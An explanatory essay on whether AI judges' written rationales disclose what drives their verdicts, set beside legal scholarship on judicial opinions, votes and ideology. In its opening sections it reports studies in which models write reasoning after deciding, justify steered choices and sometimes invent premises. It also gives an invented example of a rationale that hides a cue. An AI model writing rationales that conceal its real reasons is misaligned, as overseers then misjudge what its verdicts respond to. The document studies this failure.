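# Do AI judges' written rationales reveal what actually drives their verdicts?

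## What would it mean for a written reason to drive a verdict?

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answer or picks the better of two. Companies that build chat models use AI judges to test finished models and to provide feedback for training new ones, because human readers are too slow and expensive for the number of comparisons involved. The judge's choice or score is its verdict, and many judges also write a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict. People tend to read the rationale as an account of how the model reached its verdict, but it is less clear whether they should. An engineer who believes the sentence "Answer B is more accurate" will look for factual errors in answer A, which is the wrong place to look if B won because it was longer.

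Scholars have long had a similar doubt about court opinions, the written reasons that courts publish for their outcomes. Some treat opinions as the cause of outcomes, while others treat them as rationalizations, composed to fit a result reached on other grounds. These scholars can't observe a court judge's thinking directly, so they had to devise tests that don't require it, and the tests carry over to AI judges fairly well. But "the reasons drove the verdict" can mean several things, and a test for one of them may not provide evidence about the others.

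### How a generative reward model works

Once a chat model can write fluently, its developers usually refine it by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes answers, a second model called the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model stands in for the people whose preferences the developers want to satisfy.

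The traditional design is the scalar reward model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y), with no words attached. Developers fit it to pairs of answers in which someone has marked a winner, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) sets out as follows:

P(winner beats loser) = σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%; if the winner scores 2 points more, it is about 88%. Training raises the marked winner's score relative to the loser's. When length or formatting inflates a score, the output doesn't show it.

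A generative reward model compares answers in writing. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes one that reads the conversation so far, the user's new request and two candidate answers. It writes about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). During training, the chat model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The developers arrange these in a ring and compare each answer only with its two neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. An answer's reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons, before some adjustments for length. With 128 prompts in a batch, one training step produces 2,048 rationales, but the reward formula uses only the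 scores and not the text of the rationales.

Other pipelines extract the signal differently. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, feed only the choice of winner into an algorithm that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a version that asks the model for an explanation and then a verdict such as "A", and uses the model's log-probability of writing that letter as the reward. NVIDIA's larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has a generative reward model that can score two answers on several stated principles before giving overall scores, and only the overall scores count as reward. Its successor, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), replaces the overall score with the mean of the scores on each rubric, so the parts of the assessment count toward the reward, though still only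 as numbers.

The generative reward model is also trained, usually by grading only its verdicts. The formula in *Nemotron 3 Nano* subtracts 10 points for a badly formatted output, plus the size of each error in the two scores and the ranking. If human annotators gave scores of 5 and 2 with a ranking of 1, and the model gave 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, the reward is −2. It would be the same whether the model's rationale was insightful or full of platitudes. *J1* (2025), a widely copied recipe for AI judges that reason before choosing, gives a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise, with an extra reward for staying consistent when the order of the two answers is swapped. *RM-R1* (2025) rewards only correctness.

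*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model is rewarded only for a correct verdict, its expected reward equals its probability of reaching one. Two AI judges that are each right 80% of the time therefore earn the same expected reward, whatever they write. Training does affect the rationale indirectly when the model writes it before the verdict. The probability of a correct verdict is then a sum over all the rationales the model might write, each weighted by how likely it is and how often a correct verdict follows it, so rationales that tend to precede correct verdicts become more common. Those rationales are useful for reaching the verdict, but they can still leave out much of what drove it.

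### How an appellate opinion comes about

The order of events at the US Supreme Court is public, though the discussions are secret. The parties file written arguments, called briefs, and their lawyers then answer the justices' questions in open court. Within days the justices meet alone. Each states a view of the case without interruption, in descending order of seniority, and then each casts an initial vote (Michigan Public, 2022). A justice is assigned to write the opinion only after this vote, and so starts with an outcome to support. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society, the Chief Justice assigns the opinion if he voted with the majority, and otherwise the senior justice on that side does.

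Justia's *Stages of a Supreme Court Case* explains that a majority of the justices must then sign the draft before it becomes official, and that its author must make it express the views of everyone who voted with the majority. The opinion therefore gives reasons that at least five justices could sign, which may not be the reasons that moved any one of them. But the vote is provisional during drafting, so an opinion written after the vote can still affect the final count. The journalist Roos reports that in a close case a wavering justice may withhold approval until the dissent has circulated, and that justices occasionally switch sides.

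Some other appellate courts write earlier. A judge writing in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says the panel confers the day before oral argument and comes away with "a tentative opinion in mind". *Pre-Argument Draft Dissemination* (2004) reports that a minority of appellate courts send the parties questions in advance and that, much more rarely, a court sends a draft of its tentative ruling. Judges who write a draft before argument may find that its reasoning fails while they can still change the result. Written reasons can't affect the result in this way when the judges vote first and don't change their votes.

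### Discovery, justification and three causal pictures

In 1938, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone came to hold a conclusion, from the context of justification, the argument that supports it. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure for other reasons. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to court judges, who may reach a result by hunch but still owe the parties a sound legal argument for it.

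On this view, a good opinion shows that an outcome is defensible but leaves open how the court reached it. That may be enough for the losing party, because an appeal depends on whether the law supports the result. Someone training a chat model needs to know about discovery, the process that produced the verdict, because that process will run again on the next two thousand pairs. If it responds to length or to labels, it may misjudge those pairs even when the argument for this verdict is sound.

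There are three broad ways in which a case, the reasons and the verdict could hang together:

- **Reasons first:** case → reasons → verdict
- **Verdict first:** case → verdict → reasons
- **Together:** case → (reasons ⇄ verdict)

In the reasons-first picture, the facts and the law suggest certain reasons, and those reasons settle the outcome, so changing them would change the outcome. Court opinions are written roughly as if judges decide this way. In the verdict-first picture, something about the case produces the outcome directly and the reasons come afterwards to fit it, so the outcome would be the same even if the reasons were different. *Legal Reasoning*, a survey of the psychology of legal thinking, attributes the verdict-first picture to the legal realists, who hold that court judges reach their conclusions first and then justify them.

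The third picture has the best experimental support. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave college students a complex legal case full of conflicting arguments. The students rated how far they agreed with each argument in isolation before seeing the case, and again after reaching a verdict. If verdicts simply followed from the arguments, the ratings could have stayed the same. Instead, Simon (2004) and co-workers report that in this line of experiments, inferences supporting the chosen side grew stronger while those supporting the rejected side weakened, and the gap widened as the decision took shape. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, concludes that premises determine conclusions and that conclusions also reshape premises. The participants were students, and experienced judges may behave differently. Still,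 the result makes it hard to sort all written reasons into real causes and cover stories. A participant who cites an argument as decisive may be right that it mattered but wrong about how strong it seemed at first.

For an AI judge, "verdict" in these pictures can mean either the letter the model prints or a commitment inside the network that exists before the model prints anything. A judge that prints its reasons first may still fit the verdict-first picture, if an earlier commitment shaped both the reasons and the letter.

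### Correctness, causal influence and disclosure

People who ask whether a rationale is any good usually have one of three things in mind, and discussions slide between them.

One question is whether the rationale is correct, meaning that its claims about the two answers are true and support the verdict. Sun and colleagues check whether the claims have support in the text, whether the rationale covers the differences that matter, and whether the verdict follows from what the rationale has established. The last check is strict because it assumes the worst case for anything the rationale has not established. Suppose accuracy counts for 40% of the grade and other qualities for 60%, and the rationale establishes only that answer A wins on accuracy. If A loses on everything else, the tally is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the rationale is not enough to support a verdict for A.

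A second question is whether the rationale has causal influence, meaning that changing it, with everything else fixed, would change the verdict. The third is disclosure, or whether the rationale names the factors that affected the verdict.

A rationale can give an unsound reason for a verdict and still disclose what drove it, as an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points; answer B is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. The generative reward model correctly picks A, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan. *R-Align* counts this as a right verdict with an unsound reason, which is fair as a judgment of correctness. But if the bullet points did lead the model to pick A, the rationale is informative because it discloses that. A model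 that learned to write about empathy instead, while still responding to bullet points, would score better on correctness, but its rationales would reveal less to its overseers about what drives its verdicts.

Causal influence and disclosure also come apart, which is less obvious. Take an invented case. A user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. Answer A gives the vinegar method in two sentences. Answer B gives the same method in five paragraphs, with quantities and timings. Someone attaches a label to B: "Author: domain expert." The label is a cue, a detail that should not matter to the verdict. The AI judge writes that B is admirably detailed and precise where A is thin, and chooses B. Now suppose that a researcher can take the label away, and can also paste in a rationale of the researcher's own choosing before the model gives its verdict. The results are these:

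| Label on answer B | Rationale before the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The model's own: praises B's detail | B |
| None | The model's own: praises A's brevity | A |
| Expert | Pasted in: praises A's brevity | A |
| None | Pasted in: praises B's detail | B |

The verdict follows the rationale in every row, and with the rationale fixed, the label makes no difference. The rationale therefore has as much causal influence as a rationale can have. It is also correct, since B does contain more detail. But it omits the label, which produced the praise that in turn produced the verdict. An auditor who read a thousand rationales like this one would conclude that the model favors detailed answers, even though that preference disappears when the labels are removed.

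A written reason can also fully disclose what drove a verdict without having influenced it. For example, a model might print "B" and then write, accurately, that the expert label swayed it.

Formal definitions in this field do not always separate disclosure from causal influence. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) describe rationalized explanations as persuasive texts that cite features which did not cause the decision, which is close to a failure of disclosure. But their formal condition for a faithful explanation is that reading it should not change the odds of any verdict for someone who already knows the evidence. This is too strict for an AI judge that writes its reasons before its verdict. Such models generate text with some randomness, so a judge's reasons may focus on accuracy and lead to A on one run, then focus on tone and lead to B on another. Reading the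 explanation would then change the odds a great deal because the explanation influenced the verdict, and the condition would count it as unfaithful for that reason. Tapwal and colleagues grant that the condition is hard to verify directly, and in their experiments they instead change the labels, keep the texts fixed and record whether the verdict and the rationale change.

### Why the order of writing matters

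A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the text before it. In a verdict-first format, the model states its choice before explaining it, so the explanation cannot have caused the choice. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From* (2026) applies this to agents that act on what they see, making the agent decide before it explains so that the decision cannot draw on the reasoning. If a model reasons in a hidden trace before its visible output, that trace may have shaped the verdict, even though the explanation that follows did not. A justice can read a draft opinion and change sides, but an AI judge working in a single pass cannot take back a verdict it has already written.

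When an AI judge writes its rationale first, the verdict formally depends on the rationale. Raychev and colleagues describe this as two draws. The model first draws a reasoning text z given the prompt and the two answers, then draws the verdict given the prompt, the answers and z. The format doesn't guarantee that the verdict depends on z in practice, and how much it does is an empirical question. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of AI judges that must fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field, found that the reasoning text already commits the model to a verdict, which the verdict token only copies. So the decision is made before the verdict token, either during the reasoning or before it begins.

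Writing out reasoning first does generally change verdicts. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran small Qwen 3 models as AI judges with and without a reasoning step and found the reasoning versions about 10 percentage points more accurate. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 60% to 79% on a set of hard chat comparisons. The gain may not come from the stated reasons, because a longer text also gives the model more computation before it chooses. More accurate judges also don't reliably train better models. Raychev and colleagues used AI judges that reason and ones that answer immediately to train story-writing models. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but the immediate ones trained the better writer in seven of eight matched settings. The two groups of judges had learned by different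 methods, and the model that rated the stories also answers immediately, so the result is at best suggestive about the effect of reasoning itself.

Researchers have also looked for signs in models' internal activity that a decision precedes the written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers shifted the internal activity toward the opposite decision, the model changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and its written reasoning often justified the change. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for answers to questions. Models steered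 toward a wrong answer sometimes invented premises to support it, or gave true premises from which it did not follow.

Other experiments suggest instead that the answer forms as the model writes its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) cut models off after each step of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. Fewer than 4% of the answers the models eventually got right were available after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually after that. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) placed a probe at the end of the prompt, before any rationale, and recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%.

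None of these four studies had models compare two answers, and their results may disagree because their tasks differ. A model can decide immediately whether to call a tool, but not how to answer a problem that takes several steps to work out. Choosing the better of two answers could resemble either task, depending on whether it requires checking a proof or just a preference about tone. Probe results also don't settle causal influence either way. A probe that finds nothing may have missed a signal stored in a form it cannot read, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* warns that its own null result does not show that the rationale is necessary. A probe that finds an early leaning does not show that the leaning determines the outcome, and the range from 7% to 79% in the steering results suggests that some leanings constrain the model much more than others.

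## Can a court judge's politics predict votes better than the opinions do?

Researchers can't train a probe on a court judge, but they can compare the judge's votes with facts that the opinions leave out, especially the judge's politics. If those facts predict the votes well, the published reasons are probably incomplete. Political scientists have studied this since the 1940s, but the suspicion that opinions omit some of the real reasons is older, and one of its frankest statements came from a judge.

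In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years' experience, says that in hard cases he studied all the material, thought it over and then waited for "the hunch", a feeling about which side should win. In one patent suit, the two sides disagreed over whether a device was a real invention. He waited until he had a hunch that it was, then wrote an opinion to support that result. The hunch satisfied one lawyer, who believed in hunches, and the opinion satisfied the other, who believed in legal logic. Hutcheson calls the explanation of a decision its "apologia". He also endorses the law professor Max Radin's account, in which a judge first decides which way the case ought to go and then searches for a legal category that fits.

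Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later sat on a federal appeals court, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that people usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises, and that court judges do the same. He thought a judge's whole personality determines the conclusion, including sympathies and dislikes the judge may not notice. In *Courts on Trial* (1949), he argued that a trial judge often decides the case by deciding which witness to believe, and can then write an opinion that correctly applies the law to facts chosen to support the outcome.

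Hutcheson's testimony is weaker support for the verdict-first picture than it seems. His hunch came after he had read the briefs and the authorities, so the law could have shaped it, and he used the method only in difficult cases. He was also reporting on his own mind. Frank's theory predicts very little, because if each court judge's private quirks decide cases, an outsider can't say in advance how anyone will vote. The political scientists who followed replaced personality with something they could measure.

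### Three models of a justice's vote

In 1941, C. Herman Pritchett counted which Supreme Court justices dissented together. The dissenters fell into two groups that matched their reputations as liberals and conservatives, and only two justices ever joined a dissenter from the other group. Because all the justices had the same facts and similar legal training, Pritchett inferred that something besides the facts and the law was dividing them.

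Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth turned this into a full theory, the attitudinal model, which holds that justices vote by comparing the facts of a case with their own ideological values. *Linking Party to Judicial Ideology in American Courts* quotes them putting it bluntly: "Rehnquist votes the way he does because he is extremely conservative". The theory is specifically about the Supreme Court, whose justices are unusually free to vote as they like because they serve for life and no higher court can reverse them.

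In the legal model, the traditional alternative, justices vote by applying the Constitution, statutes and precedents (earlier decisions that courts are supposed to follow) to the facts. In the strategic model, justices want certain policies, as in the attitudinal model, but must also anticipate what their colleagues and Congress will do. A justice may then vote for a second-best result to avoid a worse one.

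In the legal model, judges reason their way to a verdict, while in the attitudinal model they choose the verdict first. In the strategic model, the written reasons are partly the result of bargaining. *Marshalling the Court* (Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Maltzman, 1998) used Justice Brennan's private papers to count drafts of majority opinions. Justices circulated 2.8 drafts on average, and about 20% more when they wrote for a bare majority than when they wrote for a unanimous Court. They evidently care what an opinion says, since lower courts will have to follow it, but they could still have chosen the winner on other grounds.

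### Scoring the votes

Ideology coding uses two numbers, one for how a justice votes and one for the justice's politics. To get the first, coders assign each case to an issue area, which determines which side counts as liberal. *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited* (Segal, Epstein and colleagues, 1995) sets out the rules. In civil liberties cases, a vote for a criminal defendant or for someone claiming a civil right is liberal. In economic cases, liberal votes favor unions, injured people and government regulation of business. One exception is a vote for a white applicant who challenges an affirmative action program, which coders count as conservative even though the applicant is claiming a right. A justice's voting record is the percentage of their votes in an area that are liberal. Thurgood Marshall's was 81.4% in civil liberties cases and Clarence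 Thomas's was 28.3%.

The issue area a coder assigns to a case can determine whether a vote counts as liberal or conservative. When a worker objects on free-speech grounds to paying a union, a vote for the worker is liberal if the coder files the case under the First Amendment but conservative if the coder files it under unions. A coder who already knows that the Court's conservatives sided with the worker may be more inclined to file it under unions. *Confirmation Bias in the United States Supreme Court Judicial Database* (Harvey and Woodruff, 2013) found evidence that coders' expectations about the Court had influenced the standard database in this way. Any such bias makes conservative justices look more reliably conservative than they are and inflates the correlation between politics and votes.

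### Scoring the justices

A justice's ideology score should come from a source other than the justice's votes, because using votes to explain votes is circular. Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, used editorials about each nominee published between nomination and confirmation in four leading newspapers, two liberal and two conservative. Coders classified the descriptions of the nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative and ignored remarks unrelated to politics. If six of ten usable descriptions are liberal, three moderate and one conservative, the score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 (all conservative) to +1 (all liberal).

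The editorials avoid the circularity because they were written before the nominee cast any votes on the Court. But some nominees drew few editorials. The four papers published 47 on Thomas and only two on Marshall. Robert Jackson, a Franklin Roosevelt appointee, has a perfect liberal score of 1.00, largely because two editorials mentioned his loyalty to the New Deal, but he cast liberal votes in only 40.4% of civil liberties cases.

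*Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) instead estimates justices' positions from their votes. It uses 3,450 divided cases from 1953 to 1999 and records only whether each justice voted to reverse or affirm the lower court. Nobody has to label a vote liberal or conservative, so the method avoids the bias that Harvey and Woodruff describe.

Their model places each justice at a point θ on a line. A case offers two policies, one at position a if the Court affirms and one at position r if it reverses. The justice dislikes each policy in proportion to its squared distance from θ, so the advantage of reversing is

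(θ − a)² − (θ − r)² = (a² − r²) + 2(r − a)θ

The first term depends only on the case, and Martin and Quinn call it α. The multiplier on θ also depends only on the case, and they call it β. After adding random noise for everything else that might affect a vote, they get

P(justice votes to reverse) = Φ(α + βθ)

where Φ, the standard normal curve's cumulative function, gives a probability much as σ does in the Bradley-Terry model, with zero again meaning 50%.

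This invented case uses three real justices, whose positions come from the version of the model that keeps each justice's position fixed over a career. The lower court's ruling is at a = 0 and the alternative is slightly to its right, at r = 0.5, so α = 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and β = 2 × 0.5 = 1.

| Justice | Position θ | α + βθ | Chance of voting to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall | −2.02 | −2.27 | 1% |
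| White | 0.42 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Rehnquist | 3.00 | 2.75 | 99.7% |

White's position is just to the right of 0.25, the midpoint between the two policies, so he is about equally likely to vote either way. If the lower court's ruling were the more conservative of the two policies, β would be negative and Marshall would be the justice likely to vote to reverse. If β were near zero, the justices' positions would hardly affect their votes.

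All these numbers are unknown at first, and the method estimates them by finding positions and case values that make the actual votes likely. It also uses some starting assumptions that put Rehnquist on the right rather than the left. Under the values above, the chance that Marshall votes to affirm while White and Rehnquist vote to reverse is about 0.99 × 0.57 × 0.997, or 56%. The chance that Marshall and White vote to reverse while Rehnquist votes to affirm is about 2 in 100,000. If the records contained many splits of the second kind, the estimates would have to change. The full model also allows each justice's position to change a little from one term to the next. Harry Blackmun, for example, started well to the right of center and was well to the left by the time he retired.

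### How strongly scores and votes go together

Segal and Cover found a correlation of 0.80 between editorial scores and liberal voting in civil liberties cases for the 18 justices from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy. Squaring the correlation shows that the scores account for about 64% of the differences among those justices' voting records. A correlation of 0.80 is high by the standards of psychology. *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (Segal, 2017) puts the typical correlation between attitudes and behavior at about 0.3.

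Segal and colleagues later extended the data back to Roosevelt's and Truman's appointees and found a correlation of only 0.47 for that earlier group. Two justices accounted for much of the shortfall. The scores predict liberal votes in 65.8% of civil liberties cases for Jackson, who actually cast them in 40.4%, and in 54.2% for William O. Douglas, who cast them in 88.4%. Without those two, the correlation rises to 0.72, but removing the worst predictions from a group of eleven would improve almost any theory's fit. Economic cases were harder to predict in both periods, with a correlation of 0.61 for the later justices.

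The political scientist Howard Gillman objected that Segal and Spaeth had based their argument on civil liberties cases, where ideology is most likely to matter, and asked for a figure that covered the whole docket. When Segal and Spaeth calculated it, the correlation went from 0.758 to 0.757. For the eight justices on the Roberts Court before the 2016 term, Segal reports 0.94. A correlation based on so few justices is fragile. The scores have also probably become more accurate, because presidents now choose nominees whose views they know and newspapers write more editorials about them, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that justices have become more political.

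Vote-based scores fit the votes even better, but the reasoning is again circular. Martin and Quinn compare their fixed positions with justices' career voting and find correlations, ignoring the sign, of 0.86 for civil rights and 0.70 for economics, against 0.63 and 0.43 for editorial scores. They present this as a success, and it is one as measurement, but it is worth much less as an explanation because the scores are built partly from the votes they are used to explain. Scores from earlier terms can still forecast later votes, but they would do so whatever the reason for the justice's consistency.

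All of these correlations, however independent the score, compare justices' career averages, so they don't show what decided individual cases. They also don't show how much votes differ. Suppose three justices with scores of −1, 0 and +1 cast liberal votes 48%, 50% and 52% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the two extremes differ by only 4 percentage points. The actual gap between Marshall and Thomas is over 50 percentage points, which is better evidence than the correlation that politics (or something that goes with it) matters a good deal.

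In *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, Ho and Quinn (2010), the second of whom helped create the scores, point out that a scale fitted to justices' votes may reflect differences in legal philosophy as easily as differences in politics. Some justices read the Constitution according to its original meaning, while others allow its meaning to develop. If the first group usually reaches conservative results, a model of the votes will put them on the right even if none of them cares about the results. Editorial scores have the same problem, because a newspaper that calls a nominee conservative may be describing how the nominee reads statutes.

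### Whether dissenters come to accept a precedent

Segal and Spaeth sought a more direct test to separate legal reasons from preferences. Most justices who follow a precedent agree with it anyway, so their votes are weak evidence of whether it has any force. Better evidence comes from justices who dissented when the Court set the precedent. SCOTUSblog gives the example of a justice who dissented from *Roe v. Wade* and then faced later abortion cases. If precedent binds, such a justice should start voting in line with the decision instead of continuing to vote against it.

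In Segal and Spaeth's 1996 study, justices who had dissented from a precedent cast 346 votes in later cases on the same issues. They stuck to their original preferences in 90.8% of those votes and followed the precedent in the other 9.2%, about 32 votes. *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (Spaeth and Segal, 1999) extended the test across the Court's history and again found that dissenters rarely shift. The little influence that precedent did have was in the least prominent cases.

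They count a precedent as influencing a justice only if it leads to a result that the justice would not otherwise have reached. This strict definition is useful because it is close to what causal influence means for an AI judge's rationale. But they test it on justices who dissented from the precedent. Those justices have considered the majority's argument, rejected it and usually said so in print, so they are the least likely to be persuaded by it later. The precedent may have more effect on justices who joined the Court afterwards and never took a side.

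A second problem is that a justice who keeps voting against a precedent is voting consistently with the reasons in the original dissent. The result is strong evidence that the majority's reasons didn't sway the dissenters, but no evidence that the dissenters' own reasons had no effect on their votes.

Spriggs and Hansford (2002), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, found a larger role for law when they studied which precedents the Court overrules. They followed 5,971 decisions from the 1946 to 1995 terms, of which the Court overruled 97, and estimated each decision's risk of being overruled in each year. The risk was higher when a precedent was ideologically further from the later Court, as the attitudinal model predicts. Two legal norms also mattered. The Court was less likely to overrule a decision that interpreted a statute, which Congress can amend, than one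 that interpreted the Constitution. It was more likely to overrule a decision that it had already criticized or narrowed.

The finding about statutes is easier to interpret than the one about precedent, because a Court that dislikes a precedent may narrow it first and overrule it later for the same political reason. *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* reports a similar result for strong negative treatment short of overruling, and the same doubt applies to that result.

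### The 2002 forecasting contest

All these studies examine votes already cast. In *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004) instead posted forecasts before each oral argument in the term that began in October 2002. One set of forecasts came from a statistical model and the other from 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for a Supreme Court justice.

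The model used six facts about each case: which federal circuit it came from, the issue area, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. It used 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices to build classification trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions ending in a forecast. The first question in Sandra Day O'Connor's tree was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the model predicted that she would vote to reverse. The model did not use precedent, statutory text or the Court's written opinions.

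The model predicted 75.0% of 68 case outcomes correctly, while 59.1% of the experts' outcome forecasts were correct. On individual votes, the experts were slightly more accurate, at 67.9% to the model's 66.7%. The model still did better on outcomes because it was much better at predicting the votes of O'Connor, who often held the deciding vote and whose votes the experts predicted least accurately.

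The model's lead over the experts in predicting outcomes is less secure than it looks. If each case counts once and the majority of its experts makes the forecast, the experts' accuracy is between 59% and 66%, depending on how one treats ties, and the lead is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The Court reversed the lower court in 63% of Martin and Quinn's 3,450 divided cases. At that rate, a forecaster who always predicted reversal would have beaten the individual experts and come within 12 percentage points of the model.

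The contest also didn't cleanly separate politics from law. The experts read opinions and briefs, but two-thirds of those surveyed also rated the justices' policy preferences on the issue as important to their forecasts. Martin and colleagues say their trees should not be read as causes. Still, the contest shows that, for many cases, close knowledge of the Court's past reasoning gave forecasters little advantage over a few crude facts.

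The experts, however, clearly did better than the model on "judicial power" cases, which mostly concern narrow points of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, about whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly predicted a unanimous affirmance, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight such cases, but under the attitudinal model, justices have little reason to prefer either side in cases of this kind.

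The model could not distinguish between two cases from the same term, *Grutter* and *Gratz*, in which white applicants challenged the University of Michigan's admissions policies for its law school and its undergraduate college. The cases had the same six characteristics, so the model predicted that O'Connor would vote against the university in both. She voted against the undergraduate policy, which gave minority applicants a fixed number of points, but upheld the law school's, which considered applicants individually. In writing, she gave that difference as her reason. It may still be a rationalization, but the direction of the lower court's ruling alone can't explain why she split her votes.

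### Hard cases and randomly assigned judges

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases and tends to choose ones on which lower courts disagree. Disputes with a clear legal answer mostly end earlier, because the parties settle or a lower court applies the rule. Studies of the Court therefore cover the cases in which the law is least decisive and politics can influence votes the most. Even so, *The Behavior of Federal Judges* reports that the ideologically divided Court is unanimous in more than 30% of its cases. Martin and Quinn have to leave those cases out, because a unanimous vote doesn't show how the justices' positions differ.

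Trial courts don't pick their cases, and many federal trial courts assign them to judges at random. Over enough cases, judges in the same court should receive similar defendants, so differences in their sentences must come from the judges. In *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, Cohen and Yang (2018) used this random assignment to study more than 500,000 federal defendants. They measured each judge's politics by the party of the president who appointed the judge.

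Black defendants received longer sentences than similar non-Black defendants, and the gap was 3.0 months wider among judges appointed by Republican presidents than among judges appointed by Democrats. This difference is 65% of the baseline racial gap, which implies a baseline of roughly 4.6 months. Women received shorter sentences than similar men, and that gap was 2.0 months wider among Republican appointees, a difference equal to 17% of the baseline gender gap. Other characteristics of the judges did not explain either difference.

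This is stronger evidence than a correlation among nine justices. The sample is enormous, nobody had to label a sentence liberal or conservative, and random assignment of cases rules out the explanation that Republican appointees saw more serious ones. But the judges' politics were not randomly assigned, so party could still stand in for some trait that the study didn't measure. Cohen and Yang compared sentences, not the reasons judges gave for them, but a defendant's race is not a lawful ground for a longer sentence, so judges are very unlikely to state it as a reason.

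The differences also grew substantially when the law gave judges more discretion, as one would expect if strict legal rules limit the influence of politics. A pure attitudinal model does not easily explain this, although it was designed for the Supreme Court, where judges have the most discretion.

### Whether doctrine changes votes

If legal reasons do affect votes, a change in doctrine should change how justices respond to the facts. Richards and Kritzer (2002), in *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making*, tested this on free speech cases. They proposed that some landmark decisions create a "jurisprudential regime", a shared framework that tells justices which facts matter and how closely to examine the government's conduct. For free speech, they identified two such decisions from 1972, *Chicago Police Department v. Mosley* and *Grayned v. Rockford*. These distinguished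 laws that restrict speech because of its content from laws that apply whatever the speaker says, such as a limit on noise near a school.

Richards and Kritzer fitted a statistical model of the justices' votes that included both ideology and the facts of each case. Ideology mattered both before and after 1972, but the weights on the facts changed between the two periods, broadly as the new doctrine required. If the doctrine had not influenced votes, the justices would have had no particular reason to start treating content-based laws differently once the Court had announced it.

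Lax and Rader (2010), in *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making*, argued that the test finds such changes too easily because it treats each vote as a separate observation, even though the nine votes in a case are all influenced by the particulars of that case. In the extreme case where all nine votes always moved together, 100 cases would provide only 100 independent observations rather than 900, and the true margin of error would be three times as wide as the calculated one. Lax and Rader instead used a randomization test, which shuffles which cases count as before or after the landmark and checks how often an equally large change appears by chance. With this stricter test, they found little evidence that precedents affected the voting.

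Their criticism of the statistics is sound and greatly weakens the original result, but it does not show that there is no effect. The Court hears few free-speech cases in a term, so a test that accounts for the grouping of votes can easily miss a moderate effect.

### What a good prediction leaves open

The forecasting contest and the sentencing study make it hard to believe that court judges' written reasons are complete. In both, a factor that judges seldom mention predicts their decisions, and in the sentencing study it does so among comparable defendants. This is mainly evidence that judges poorly disclose what influences their decisions.

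Success at predicting votes from a judge's politics is only weak evidence that politics causes those votes, as two hypothetical justices show. Justice A is a conservative who finds arguments from original meaning persuasive and always votes for the side A thinks has the better argument. In 90 of 100 cases, those arguments favor the conservative side. Justice B wants conservative results, votes for them in the same 90 cases, and has a clerk supply arguments from original meaning afterwards. A forecaster who knows only that both are conservative will predict 90 of each justice's 100 votes correctly. The two could also have identical editorial scores, Martin-Quinn scores and opinions.

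The difference between A and B would appear only if someone could change the argument. If A saw convincing historical evidence that the original meaning favors the other side, A would switch votes. B would still vote the same way, and the clerk would find another argument. Researchers who code judges' ideology don't change the arguments, so they can show that politics predicts both judges' votes, but not which judge would have voted differently if given a better argument.

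## Can an AI judge's hidden leanings be measured from its verdicts?

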